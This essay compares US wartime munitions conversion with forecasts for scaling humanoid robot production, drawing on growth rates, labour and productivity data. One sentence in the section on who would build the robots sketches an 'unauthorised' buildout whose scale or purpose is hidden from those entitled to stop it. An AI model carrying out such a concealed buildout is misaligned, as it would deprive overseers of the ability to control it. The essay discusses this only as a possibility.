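# Disanalogies between wartime munitions conversion and scaling general-purpose robots

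## The wartime conversion and the claim drawn from it about robots

Industrial conversion means using existing civilian factories, tools and workers to make a different product, rather than building new plants for it. In the best-known case, US makers of cars and other consumer goods switched to munitions during the Second World War. "Munitions" in its broad wartime sense covers all military goods, including aircraft, tanks and ships. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington defence think tank, puts American output from July 1940 to July 1945 at 296,429 aircraft, 88,410 tanks and about 2.7 million machine guns.

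Some writers on artificial intelligence use this record to predict how quickly robot production could grow. They reason that if better software and hardware one day produce a machine that can do most of the manual work a person can, car factories could switch to making it about as fast as Detroit switched to tanks. Whether that follows depends on why the wartime ramp-up went quickly and whether a robot industry would have the same advantages.

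### From trial orders to peak output

American officers began planning to convert civilian industry to arms production long before the war. Most private arms makers had left the business after 1918, and by Wanek's account the War Department's six remaining arsenals could make only a tenth of what an army of one million would need. The department therefore drew up industrial mobilisation plans in 1930, 1933, 1936 and 1939. Its staff surveyed about 25,000 private plants and marked some 10,000 as suitable for war work. In 1938 Congress approved "educational orders", small trial contracts that paid a firm to tool up for a difficult item and learn how to make it. The gun maker Winchester estimated that one such order let it start full production of the M1 rifle a year sooner.

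The first large orders came from abroad. *Arsenal of Democracy* (Hacker, 2025) reports that Britain and France bought five times as many American aircraft as the US government did in 1938, and were willing to pay for new American engine factories. After Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, Congress let countries at war buy American arms if they paid cash and transported the goods themselves. The German attack on France and the Low Countries in May 1940 led President Roosevelt to seek equipment for an army of two million and another 25,000 aircraft. US defence spending rose from $3.6 billion in 1940 to $17.8 billion in 1941. Carmakers mostly went on making cars, and sold 3.7 million in 1940 in a market that had only just recovered from the Depression.

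Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 brought the United States into the war and gave Roosevelt powers he had lacked in peacetime. In January 1942 he set up the War Production Board, which could stop civilian production and allocate materials. At its first meeting, the board told carmakers to stop making cars once they had filled their January quotas. Munitions output still grew only modestly in the first half of 1942. It rose fast towards the end of the year and peaked in 1943 and 1944.

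People tend to remember the conversion as taking little more than a year, from Pearl Harbor to the start of the peak. Hacker counts nearly five years, from the Munich Agreement of 1938, when the first preparations began. Planners and industrial leaders had expected 18 months. The longer count is fairer for an industry that starts from almost nothing, because American firms and officials did much of the slow work before December 1941. Most of the new ammunition plants, for instance, were already running by then.

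### What "conversion" covered

The term "conversion" conflates three ways of obtaining a factory. Wanek explains that trucks, jeeps and small miscellaneous goods came mostly from converted civilian plants. The popular picture is accurate here, since firms that had made one kind of vehicle switched to making another. Aircraft and tanks came from both existing civilian plants and new government-funded ones. Ammunition (shells, bombs and cartridges) came mostly from new, purpose-built plants, since few commercial factories could do the work.

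The difference affects which wartime figures a writer can use. The commonly quoted totals, for aircraft and tanks, belong to the mixed case, while some very steep increases were in ammunition. In May 1940 the Army held fewer than 12,000 500-pound bombs and about 4,300 1,000-pound bombs. Hacker reports that it procured more than 33 million aircraft bombs between July 1940 and August 1945. That growth is poor evidence of what a car plant can do after retooling.

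If a robot is like a jeep, in that a car plant already has most of what it takes to make one, the claim about robots has a strong precedent. If it is more like a tank or a bomber, somebody has to build part of the capacity first. If it is like a shell, the existing industry helps mainly by supplying people who know how to set up and run a factory. That help was considerable in the war, when the government drew on a broad pool of manufacturing skill to build and staff the ammunition plants. A country with a large car industry would therefore have a head start even if none of its car plants proved usable.

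The interwar planners expected underused civilian capacity to supply 90 percent of munitions. Wanek says they falsely assumed that such capacity would adapt easily to military work, and blames the officers' limited experience of industry. The planners made this assumption although they had surveyed thousands of the factories in question. Some writers now make nearly the same inference about robots.

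### General-purpose robots and present output

A general-purpose robot can do most manual tasks that a person can do. Today's humanoids, which have roughly human bodies, are attempts to build one. The human shape is not essential, and an arm on a wheeled base might qualify if it were capable enough. The robots that industry already makes in large numbers are not general-purpose. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that about 570,000 robotic arms and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners, were produced in 2025.

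Their estimate for humanoids in 2025 is about 16,000, which is close to other counts. The research firm Omdia put the number at just over 13,000, as Fortune (2026) reports, and the market research firm IDC put it at around 18,000, according to CGTN's *IDC report* (2026).

Output has since risen a good deal. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026 and projected over 50,000 for the full year. The firm's newest figures, in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), show more than 16,000 in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports a Chinese industry committee's count of more than 40,000 from China alone in the first half. That is nearly twice Counterpoint's worldwide figure, so the two probably count different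 things. Both counts put annual world output in the tens of thousands.

Few of these robots do a worker's job. According to Counterpoint Research, over 60 percent went to entertainment, performance, research and the collection of training data in the first half of 2026. Another 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehousing and logistics, or roughly 4,000 machines combined.

### The argument for a billion robots a year

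In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025), Benjamin Todd argued that converted car factories might reach about a billion robots a year, "perhaps in under 5 years". Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, offers this as an order-of-magnitude estimate and asks readers who know manufacturing how feasible it is.

Todd first estimates demand. A humanoid cost about $100,000 when he wrote. If each doubling of output cuts the cost by a fifth, as it did in solar energy, ten doublings would bring it down to about $10,000. Because a humanoid also contains only about a tenth as much material as a car, Todd thinks the cost could eventually fall to $2,000, even allowing for the difficult parts that give fine motor control. A robot's labour would then cost well under a dollar an hour, and he expects that buyers would want around a billion robots a year. These estimates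 all depend on robots being able to replace human workers, which he says the robots of 2025 could not do.

Todd estimates robot supply by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, and at 1,500 kilograms each they weigh 135 billion kilograms. A robot weighs about 80 kilograms, so the same mass would make almost 1.7 billion robots. He assumes that conversion is 50 percent efficient, which leaves about 840 million, or a billion in round numbers.

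Nothing in this sum yields a length of time. The weight of the world's cars is a clue to how large a converted industry might become and no clue at all to how soon it would be running. For the "under 5 years" Todd relies on one sentence of history, that in the war car companies switched to planes and tanks "in a matter of years". Without conversion, his own fallback is slow. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes 17 years if output doubles annually, and from the 50,000 projected for 2026 it would still take more than 14. So the wartime analogy is worth about a decade to his conclusion. (He also expects advanced AI to speed up construction, which is a separate argument.)

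The calculation has its own weaknesses. It treats a kilogram of car and a kilogram of robot as interchangeable, and Todd concedes that some other input, such as a particular sensor, could run short. A commenter on Todd's post thinks the assembly plant is rarely the bottleneck, because car plants depend on several tiers of suppliers and robot joints require precision work that people still do largely by hand. The commenter's estimate of 20 years is a guess with no derivation, but the point about suppliers is harder to dismiss, since converting an assembly plant does not convert the firms that supply it.

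Todd's figure of a billion robots in a year uses all of the world's car production, so no cars would be made that year. The wartime conversion is a limited precedent for this because so much of the car industry was then in one country. By Wanek's figures, American firms built about 2.5 million passenger cars in 1938 and the rest of the world built about 1.5 million, so the US government could direct more than three-fifths of the world's car industry. No single government could direct that large a share today.

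Even allowing for these objections, Todd's estimate remains large. If only a tenth of the car industry converted, the same calculation would still give over 80 million robots a year, more than a thousand times the output projected for 2026. The main disagreement is about speed. Denain and Rivière imagine a huge surge in demand at the end of 2027, and assume ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers throughout. They judge 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030, and think anything above 15 million would require unusual luck. In IDC's forecast, which includes no such surge, shipments pass 510,000 in 2030 (*From Task Execution to Value Creation*, 2026).

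### Who would build the robots, and under what conditions

Much depends on who is behind the buildout. It could be state-backed, with a government ordering the robots as Washington ordered the tanks; commercial, with firms making robots for ordinary sale; or unauthorised, with those in charge hiding the scale or purpose of production from the people entitled to stop it.

Todd has a commercial buildout in mind, driven by "massive economic incentives" instead of a wartime government. This substitution has some merit. In 1940 and 1941, carmakers had a financial reason not to convert, because they were making good money from cars and thought defence contracts were riskier. Robots that could replace human labour might be worth far more than cars, in which case profit would favour the switch. Denain and Rivière similarly argue that demand could exceed any wartime shock in economic size, but they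 add that wartime governments had the authority to redirect entire industries. An unauthorised buildout would lack that authority, and could use the open market only as far as its cover story allowed.

Hacker concludes that the wartime increases were possible mainly because of the circumstances of the era, among them several years in which to mobilise before the costliest campaigns and the world's largest reserve of unused commercial capacity. Five conditions bear most directly on a robot buildout, and Todd's five years require each of them or something equally good:

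- Spare workers. The Depression had left many Americans without jobs, so war plants could hire people whom no other factory was using.
- Plant and tools. Firms had buildings and machine tools (the lathes, grinders and other machines that cut or shape metal parts) that they could turn to the new product, or could get new ones quickly.
- Contracts. The government took over much of the financial risk of equipping a factory for goods that might have no buyer after the war.
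- Government orders. Washington could curtail a civilian product, which means cutting or stopping its manufacture, and could decide who received scarce materials.
- Settled designs. A manufacturer can build tools and lines for mass production only after a design freeze, the point from which the product stays fixed.

None of the five conditions held perfectly even during the war. The main obstacles in Wanek's history of the car industry's conversion are weak government authority before Pearl Harbor, missing tools and frequent design changes. A robot buildout also doesn't need the conditions in their wartime form. Investors might carry the risk that the Treasury carried, and a high enough price might persuade a carmaker to give up a plant even though no official could order it to.

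But the wartime conditions reinforced one another, and that is difficult to recreate with money. When the War Production Board stopped car production, it freed factory space, workers and steel at the same time, and left the carmakers needing war contracts to stay in business. A robot company has to hire away car workers, bid for a plant and wait in line for gearboxes separately, and the workers and sellers are free to refuse.

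## How fast wartime output grew and which rate could carry over

To predict a date from the wartime precedent, a forecaster needs a growth rate. The usual measure is the annual growth multiplier, which is one year's output divided by the previous year's. A multiplier of 2 means output doubles every year.

Denain and Rivière collected multipliers for six products whose makers faced a sudden jump in demand, four in the Second World War and two since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They compare growth before and after the jump, and the last column below divides the later figure by the earlier one.

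| Product | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones, worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |

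From this they conclude that in the most comparable cases a shock speeds up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. The range leaves out rubber at the top and drones at the bottom. Leaving out rubber is defensible, because an industry that barely exists has no earlier trend to speed up, and the ratio then just repeats the wartime rate. (Even with massive government capital, the rubber industry took four years to build.)

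The table's multiplier of 1.32 for drones looks far too low for first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Their production grew from artisan workshops to more than two million a year. The multiplier probably describes a broader class of drones. If so, the table understates how fast output of a simple product can grow without purpose-built factories.

### Carrying over the rate or the acceleration

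One way to use these figures is to carry over the wartime rate itself. If output starts at N0 a year and grows by a factor g every year, the time it takes to reach N1 is

t = ln(N1/N0) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Going from the roughly 16,000 humanoids of 2025 to a billion a year is a 62,500-fold increase. At the fighter rate of 2.8 it takes about 10.7 years, and at the rubber rate of 4.65 about 7.2 years. At tenfold growth it takes 4.8 years.

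Counts of current robot output differ, but the starting figure matters much less than the growth rate. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives one firm's worldwide count of 19,100 for the first half of 2026 and a Chinese industry alliance's count of over 30,000 from China alone. With double the starting output, production would reach a billion robots a year only eight months sooner at the fighter rate, and less than four months sooner at tenfold growth.

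The other way is to carry over only the acceleration, so that a shock of wartime size multiplies robots' existing annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Denain and Rivière do this for a shock at the end of 2027. They assume that by then humanoid output has reached about 200,000 a year and its doubling time has lengthened from six months to about nine, so output grows about 2.5-fold a year. The shock raises that to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. Over three years, output grows by a factor of about 44 to 170, reaching 9 to 34 million a year. Their rounded range is 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

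For humanoids, carrying over only the acceleration is less cautious than carrying over the wartime rates themselves. The top of the resulting range, a multiplier of 5.5, is higher than any wartime rate in the table. Starting from the same 200,000, the fighter and rubber rates would give 4 to 20 million. The reverse is true for robotic arms, whose output doubles only every eight years. For them, the acceleration method gives multipliers of about 1.5 to 2.4, all below the fighter rate.

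So the humanoid forecast depends heavily on the present trend, which is already very steep. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, 5.3 times the figure for a year earlier. Counterpoint's count rose almost fourfold. Growth over the full year may be lower. *China's robot rush* (Chen, 2026) reports a Morgan Stanley forecast of 50,000 for China, which would be about three times the world's output in 2025. Still, humanoid production is growing about as fast as American tank production did, even though no shock has happened yet.

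If output kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 33 million a year by the end of 2030 even without a shock. Denain and Rivière doubt that this trend will last, arguing that going from a few hundred machines to a few thousand is easy and that most buyers so far want humanoids for research or marketing. They therefore assume that the doubling time lengthens to nine months, which cuts the result by a factor of four over three years. The wartime acceleration raises it by a factor of 3 to 11. The assumption about peacetime growth therefore affects the result nearly as much as the wartime evidence does.

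Investors are presumably paying for today's expansion because they expect capable robots later, so the baseline may already include part of the shock's effect, which would then be counted twice. Of the six cases, only American tank production was growing fast before the shock, and one case is weak evidence for multiplying a rate that is already high.

### Tenfold growth for five years

Todd's billion robots in five years would require output to grow about ninefold every year from its 2025 level. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI development, arrived at a similar rate when he discussed the estimate with Todd. He imagined a wartime effort run entirely by humans, in which everyone for some reason believes that humanoid robots are the key to victory. After a brief look at the data, he thought that output of combat aircraft had grown about tenfold in one to two years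 early in the war and had then slowed to roughly a doubling each year. From this he guessed that robot output might grow about tenfold a year, which would take it from 10,000 to a billion in five years. (With superintelligent AI in charge he expects much faster growth.)

Todd roughly agreed about the human-only case, but said that five years of tenfold growth sounded like a lot and that wartime industry hadn't quite managed it. It fell further short than that suggests. The aircraft figures below come from *Aircraft and Equipment*, the US Army Air Forces' record of the planes it and the Navy accepted from factories, and the tank figures come from the online compilation *U.S. arms production*.

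| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 1,689 | 4,421 | 10,780 | 24,005 | 38,895 |
| Heavy bombers | 61 | 318 | 2,615 | 9,524 | 15,173 |
| All military aircraft | 6,028 | 19,445 | 47,675 | 85,433 | 95,272 |
| Tanks | 331 | 4,052 | 24,997 | 29,497 | 17,565 |

Kokotajlo is right about the early years, when deliveries of military aircraft rose from 255 in January 1940 to 2,971 in January 1942. His extrapolation is weak because it extends the early tenfold growth and leaves out the slowdown he noticed. From 1940 to 1944, fighter output grew by a factor of 2.2 a year on average, and total aircraft output by 2.0. Fighter output did not grow in any single year by the factor of 2.8 that Denain and Rivière give, so they presumably used another series or period. If humanoid output grew by a factor of 2.2 a year, it would take 14 years to reach a billion a year.

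Heavy bomber output grew faster, almost fourfold a year for four years, or about 250-fold in all. A plain count of aircraft also hides some of the build-up, since trainers made up nearly half of all deliveries in 1941 and only 8 percent in 1944. At the bombers' growth rate, humanoid output would take a little under five years to rise 625-fold, from 16,000 to ten million a year, so the wartime record gives decent support to a forecast in the millions. A forecast of a billion requires a 62,500-fold increase, which would need growth both faster and longer-lasting than the bombers'.

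### Small bases and saturation

Tank production shows how much a small base can inflate a growth rate. From a base of 331 tanks, output rose twelvefold in 1941, sixfold in 1942 and 18 percent in 1943, then fell in 1944. The multiplier of 4.47 in the first table matches the annual average for 1940 to 1943 in these figures. Including 1944 lowers the average to 2.7, which is probably too low, because the fall that year more likely reflects smaller orders than lost capacity. Tank makers did not sustain either rate, as most of the growth came in the first two years.

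Humanoids also start from a small base, so a year or two of such growth is believable. The later years would be harder. In the fifth year of Kokotajlo's path, manufacturers would have to raise annual output from 100 million robots to a billion.

Growth in the Army's total purchases slowed in the same way. Crawford and Cook (1952), in *Procurement*, a statistical volume for the Army's official history, put the War Department's deliveries at $4.9 billion in 1941, $18.5 billion in 1942, $32.5 billion in 1943 and $36.9 billion in 1944. The largest quarterly percentage increase came in the spring of 1942, when deliveries rose 52 percent but were still less than half their later level. At that pace, deliveries would have grown more than fivefold in a year. By the first quarter of 1943, the quarterly increase had dropped to 4 percent. Crawford and Cook attribute the slowdown that year to shortages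 of manpower, materials and plant.

Economists often model this pattern with an S-shaped curve. *Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply* (Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues, 2022) uses one in which the growth rate falls as the industry nears its maximum size. The growth rate in a given year is b × (1 − C/Cmax), where b is the starting growth rate, C is the industry's current size and Cmax is its maximum size. An industry that starts with an annual multiplier of 2.8 would be down to 1.9 at half its maximum size. The formula for t above does not include this slowdown, so its results are best read as minimum times for a given starting rate.

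### Chosen cases and an early start

Forecasters pick these cases because production took off, so the averages are little evidence of how often an attempt fails. General Motors had both a success and a failure. Its Eastern Aircraft division converted car plants to build naval aircraft, and the one at Linden, New Jersey, delivered 23 fighters in 1942, 1,437 in 1943 and 3,130 in 1944, according to *Aircraft and Equipment*. Fisher Body, another General Motors division, delivered 14 of its P-75 fighters before the Army dropped the plane. A table of fast ramp-ups would leave out the P-75, but a robot that disappoints its buyers could be dropped too.

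By Hacker's account, German and Japanese war output rose by roughly constant amounts while American output compounded, so urgency alone did not produce exponential growth. Germany and Japan had concentrated on getting more out of existing factories, while the United States had first invested in building new ones, which meant fewer weapons early on.

The American war economy is an outlier even among successes. Odenweller and colleagues compiled 11 unusually fast expansions, including French nuclear power, Chinese high-speed rail, internet hosts and smartphones. Early growth across the set averaged 126 percent a year, a multiplier of about 2.3. They left out Covid-19 vaccinations as too different from the rest. Among the remaining cases, only US wartime production more than doubled each year. A forecaster who treats the wartime rate as typical of a determined effort is using the highest rate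 in a group already selected for speed.

Measuring growth from Pearl Harbor inflates the rate further, because it leaves out the earlier preparation and spending that the output of 1942 depended on. Crawford and Cook show quarterly deliveries rising from $390 million in the summer of 1940 to $1.7 billion at the end of 1941. According to Hacker, builders had finished 57 percent of the War Department's new plant construction by the time the United States entered the war. Hacker also cites the Army's finding that capacity grew only one to two years after Congress had paid for it.

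A robot buildout would have a similar lag unless firms built the factories in advance. Denain and Rivière expect makers to spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves about two years of full-speed growth before the end of 2030. If the first of the three years in their reference-class calculation brought no growth, the result would fall from 10–30 million to roughly 2.5–6 million. That is close to the lower estimates they get by looking at factories and components directly.

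### Whether stronger demand would raise the rate

Demand for robots that could replace workers might be larger than any wartime order. At Todd's eventual price of $2,000, a billion robots a year would bring in $2 trillion, and he thinks profit margins would at first be enormous. Doubts about production targets have also proved wrong before. Hacker notes that Roosevelt's May 1940 call for 50,000 aircraft a year seemed out of reach, but monthly deliveries passed that pace in August 1942.

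However, more demand speeds up production only if too little demand is holding it back. In 1943 the Army still wanted more than it could get, and shortages of people, materials and plant were limiting output. Higher prices can draw these in from elsewhere in the economy, but machines and skills that do not yet exist take time to create at any price.

The better argument for fast growth is that the humanoid industry is still small. Ten million humanoids would weigh less than 1 percent as much as the cars the world builds in a year. Robot makers could therefore expand several hundredfold before they strained supplies of labour and metal the way American war production did, although some parts, such as precision gearboxes, could run short much sooner. A billion humanoids would weigh well over half as much as a year's cars, and at that scale robot makers would face the same general shortages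 that slowed the Army's suppliers in 1943.

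## Spare workers and the skills they had

Labour shortages helped slow American war production in 1943, but workers were easy to find at the start of the decade. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1935 to date* gives 8.12 million unemployed in 1940, or 14.6 percent of the civilian labour force. By 1944 the number was 670,000, or 1.2 percent. Other counts for 1940 are lower, such as the 5.3 million that the historian Christopher Tassava cites for that summer. They differ largely because the official series counts people in government relief jobs as unemployed, but war plants could hire those people too.

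The unemployed were only part of the supply of workers. The armed forces grew from 330,000 in 1939 to over 12 million at their peak in 1945 (Field 2025, *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*). Yet the civilian labour force shrank by only about a million between 1940 and 1944, because newcomers nearly made up for the men who left. About 6.7 million additional women went to work, and more than three million of them had taken manufacturing jobs by March 1944. Local war contracts seem to have drawn women into work more than the local draft did. In Fort Wayne, Indiana, which had several converted vehicle plants, more women were doing war work by the summer of 1944 than had held any job in 1940.

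People also moved to where the plants were. The population of the West Coast, a centre of aircraft production, grew by about a third between 1940 and 1945, according to Shmoop's study guide *World War II*, though that figure includes people who weren't workers.

Wanek puts the car industry's own workforce at 516,062, about one-sixteenth of the number unemployed in 1940. These workers were valuable because they already knew about mass production. Only 8 percent of them moved to defence work at first, but by July 1942, after the government had stopped car production, about 95 percent of the industry was doing defence work.

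Idle labour explains the start of the ramp-up better than its peak. Unemployment averaged only 2.66 million in 1942, but the Army's deliveries doubled again over the next two years. The later growth had to come from women, people leaving civilian jobs, and more output per worker.

### Turning a craft into short tasks

Spare workers are of little use to a factory if the work takes years to learn. Biddle and Biddle (2020) point out in *Wartime Lessons for Industrial Mobilization in a Time of Pandemic* that manufacturers could hire workers, but not ones who had built complex aircraft or radar parts. They judge that training became as severe a bottleneck as scarce materials.

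Factories changed the job so that newcomers could do it. To attach a metal panel to a wing, a skilled fitter reads the drawing, marks and drills the holes, trims the panel until it fits, and rivets it in place. Production engineers divided work like this into a sequence of steps, and toolmakers built a jig for each one. A jig is a rigid frame that clamps the parts in position and guides the drill. Using the jig, a newcomer could drill the same holes all day without reading a drawing or judging a fit. The government's Training Within Industry programme taught foremen to train people in a similar way, by breaking a job into steps, showing each one and watching the learner repeat it.

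Much of the skill moved from the craftsman to the toolmaker who made the jig, because an inaccurate jig spoils every part that passes through it. Somebody also had to keep the steps in balance, because a delay that would hold up only one wing when a craftsman fits the whole wing can hold up everyone downstream on a line.

During the war, the aircraft industry moved away from methods that Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, describes as custom and nearly handmade. In 1941 the Glenn L. Martin company installed a conveyor line in Baltimore that halved the labour on some subassemblies. Firms also sent work to small feeder plants, each of which made a single section, such as a wingtip, and could use unskilled local people. In the median aircraft plant, the share of labour done in feeder plants rose from 10 to 30 percent. Many executives thought the arrangement was more trouble than it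 was worth, because feeder plants needed close supervision and much of their output failed inspection.

Splitting up the work therefore let a few skilled workers make use of many unskilled ones, and made the skilled workers harder to do without.

### Willow Run and the local shortages

Ford built the Willow Run plant outside Detroit to make B-24 bombers by car-industry methods, but struggled to keep the workers it hired. In June 1942 the plant employed 22,435 people. The Northern Advocate's *Delay In Willow Run Production* (1943) reported that Edsel Ford, the company's president, told visiting senators in February 1943 that over 10,000 employees had left since the summer, 5,000 of them for the armed forces. The plant then had 30,000 workers. On those figures, it had hired roughly 18,000 people to grow by fewer than 8,000. The senators blamed the lack of bombers on the shortage of manpower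 and on design changes.

Housing was one reason people left. In May 1942 federal officials announced a permanent town of 6,000 homes for the workers, but the War Production Board then cut back the plan. That August the state police evicted workers who were camping near the plant in crowded, unsanitary conditions. The government eventually built dormitories for 3,000 single people and homes for 2,500 families, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Lodge, Housing for Willow Run Bomber Plant Workers, 1945*. The plant's workforce reached 42,000. Many were migrants with few local ties, and according to a Michigan Tech history of the plant, they left for better jobs in Detroit.

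Ford eventually got its workforce. More than 15,000 women worked at Willow Run at its peak, about 35 percent of the total, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. By mid-1944 the plant was building a bomber an hour, but that was two years after it had tens of thousands of people on the payroll.

Other aircraft makers had milder versions of the same problem. In Ilzetzki's figures, the median plant lost 5 percent of its working hours to absence at the start of 1943 and about 7 percent by the end. Women, many of whom had no childcare, were absent nearly twice as often as men. At first, firms hired more people than they needed. When spare workers ran out, they paid for nurseries and buses, lobbied for housing and offered prizes for attendance.

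Some areas also had more workers than war jobs while others were short, even in the summer of 1944, when national unemployment was near 1 percent. Wanek describes a dispute that summer over letting factories resume some civilian production. Paul McNutt, who ran the War Manpower Commission, objected that new civilian jobs would keep people in the areas with a surplus. The national number of spare workers can therefore be a poor guide to whether a particular plant will find any.

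### Field's finding that productivity fell

Popular histories tend to describe all this as a production miracle. Field, an economic historian at Santa Clara University, argues that American manufacturing in fact became less efficient. He measures total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined:

productivity growth = output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth

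By this measure, manufacturing productivity rose by 3.05 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, then fell by 1.4 percent a year from 1941 to 1948. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) finds that it fell faster during the war years, by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944 and by 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945.

Output per hour of labour barely changed between 1941 and 1948. The combined productivity of labour and capital fell because capital grew by 6.75 percent a year when Field includes government-owned factories and machines. Much of that equipment was specialised for making weapons and lost its use when the war ended.

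Field trusts the comparison of 1941 with 1948 more than the wartime figures, because about 40 percent of manufacturing in 1944 went into munitions that had no market price. In his example, the unit costs of the B-24 bomber and the later B-29 both fell as their makers gained experience, but a B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24. Whether bomber makers had become more productive depends on how many B-24s a B-29 was worth, and the government was the only buyer that ever had to decide that.

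In Field's account, the decline came mainly from the sudden change in what factories made, and shortages, hoarding and stop-start production made it worse. Hugh Rockoff's *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization* (2025) compares that change with Ford's switch from the Model T to the Model A. Ford's output fell from 1.55 million cars in 1926 to 400,000 in 1927 while the company retooled, then recovered strongly.

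Other historians have mostly accepted the finding. Rockoff does, though he suspects that the war left engineers and managers more confident and readier to invest. He also finds it encouraging that the conversion took hard work and heavy spending rather than a miracle, because that means it can be repeated. Mitch (2025), in *Comments on Alexander Field*, finds the case convincing but asks what better alternative existed. Field replies that the mobilisation could hardly have gone faster. Robert Gordon remains sceptical and, according to Field (2017) in *The Impact of World War II*, thinks the mobilisation laid the foundations of postwar growth. That dispute is mostly about the decades after 1945, so it matters less for judging how quickly a factory can change over.

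Peter Meyer suggested that women, teenagers and older people had diluted the experience of the workforce. Field doubts that this explains much, partly because employers prized women for small-parts assembly, and partly because experienced men had lost some of their advantage, since what they knew was how to make the old product. A car worker who moves to a robot line could lose some of their advantage in the same way.

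Ilzetzki's study of aircraft plants seems at first to contradict Field. From January 1942, hours worked and floor space both grew about 2.5-fold, while the number of aircraft produced grew 3.5-fold. That implies a productivity gain of about 35 percent, and a much larger one if output is measured by weight. Ilzetzki used shifts in military strategy to check that the gain came from demand and not from the government choosing the best plants. When the forces wanted more bombers, for instance, every bomber plant tended to get more orders, however productive it was. A 1 percent rise in demand raised output per hour by about a third of a percent within a year. The gains were largest in plants already running close to capacity.

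Both findings can be true. Ilzetzki follows individual production lines making a given model and counts aircraft. Field looks at all manufacturing, including factories that were changing over or waiting for parts. A robot maker could expect its own line to improve quickly once it was running, even as the disruption hurt the wider economy. In the first year or two, the maker would also need more people per robot than a mature factory does.

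### Staffing a robot factory

For a buildout of moderate size, the number of workers looks manageable. Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories on the scale of Tesla's largest plants. At 2,000 builders per factory, construction would take 40,000 workers. Based on the ratio of operators to builders at battery and car plants, they estimate that running the factories would take 40,000 to 120,000 people.

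This estimate may be too low. The American firm Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, its 70,000-square-foot humanoid robot factory. At that ratio, the 110 million square feet that Denain and Rivière assume would need about 790,000 workers. They mention that RoboFab's ratio would give a higher total, but expect larger factories to need fewer people per robot. The table compares the three ratios and extends them to Todd's billion robots a year.

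| Staffing ratio taken from | Operators for 10 million a year | Operators for a billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Battery factories | 40,000 | 4 million |
| Car plants | 80,000–120,000 | 8–12 million |
| RoboFab's plan | about 790,000 | about 79 million |

If each person works 2,000 hours a year, the first two rows work out to 8 to 24 hours of labour per robot, and RoboFab's plan to about 160. The lower figures depend on a highly automated line and a design that is easy to assemble. The rows exclude workers at other firms who make gearboxes, motors and sensors.

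Even 790,000 workers is only about one and a half times the American car industry's workforce in 1940, and far fewer than the number of women who entered manufacturing during the war. A buildout of ten million robots a year would not need depression-level unemployment to supply its workers. But at car-plant ratios, a billion robots a year would need at least as many operators as there were unemployed Americans in 1940, and at anything near RoboFab's ratio it would need a large share of the world's factory workers.

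### The trades that are hard to expand

Britain's experience suggests that skilled workers run out first. Its aero-engine and ordnance factories were short of them throughout 1940, while labour in general did not become scarce until July 1941. Shortages of skilled workers, machine tools and steel had kept factories from needing more unskilled workers.

A robot industry would depend on several trades of this kind. Grinders finish the gear teeth in a reducer, the precision gearbox in a robot's joint, to within micrometres. Toolmakers make the moulds, jigs and test rigs for the production line. Technicians calibrate each joint so that its sensor measures the angle correctly. Repairers maintain the production machines and fix robots that break down. Demand for repairers grows with the number of robots at work, so it would keep rising even if annual output levelled off.

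Denain and Rivière argue that most factory jobs need no advanced skills, so firms could train people during the year it takes to build a plant. This is reasonable for assemblers, and the wartime record supports it. But Denain and Rivière do not count workers in the scarce trades separately. If one operator in ten belonged to these trades, the higher estimate for ten million robots would include 12,000 such people. That is a tiny number for a large economy, but a new plant that cannot hire its share of them may not be able to start.

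China appears better placed than the United States to staff a growing robot industry. Denain and Rivière observe that its component suppliers, robot assemblers and customers sit in the same manufacturing clusters, which lets them improve their products faster than more scattered Japanese rivals. A firm there may also be able to hire people who already do the work nearby. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Lee in the magazine *Asterisk*, the editor Clara Collier remarks that a lack of trained workers keeps coming up in discussions of bringing chip production back to America. Gearboxes are easier to make than chips, but a similar shortage could hold up an American robot industry that tried to grow quickly.

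Higher wages might only move the shortage, since a robot maker that hired grinders away from a gearbox supplier could end up with fewer gearboxes.

### Coaching by AI and the problem of tacit knowledge

AI might shorten the training. Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes "AI-directed human labour", in which workers would wear cameras and microphones, or perhaps just a phone, and an AI system would watch them work and advise them. The system could also use the recordings to improve the process across a factory and to coordinate many people on one project. Forethought expects this to come before fully automated factories because it needs no new robot hardware.

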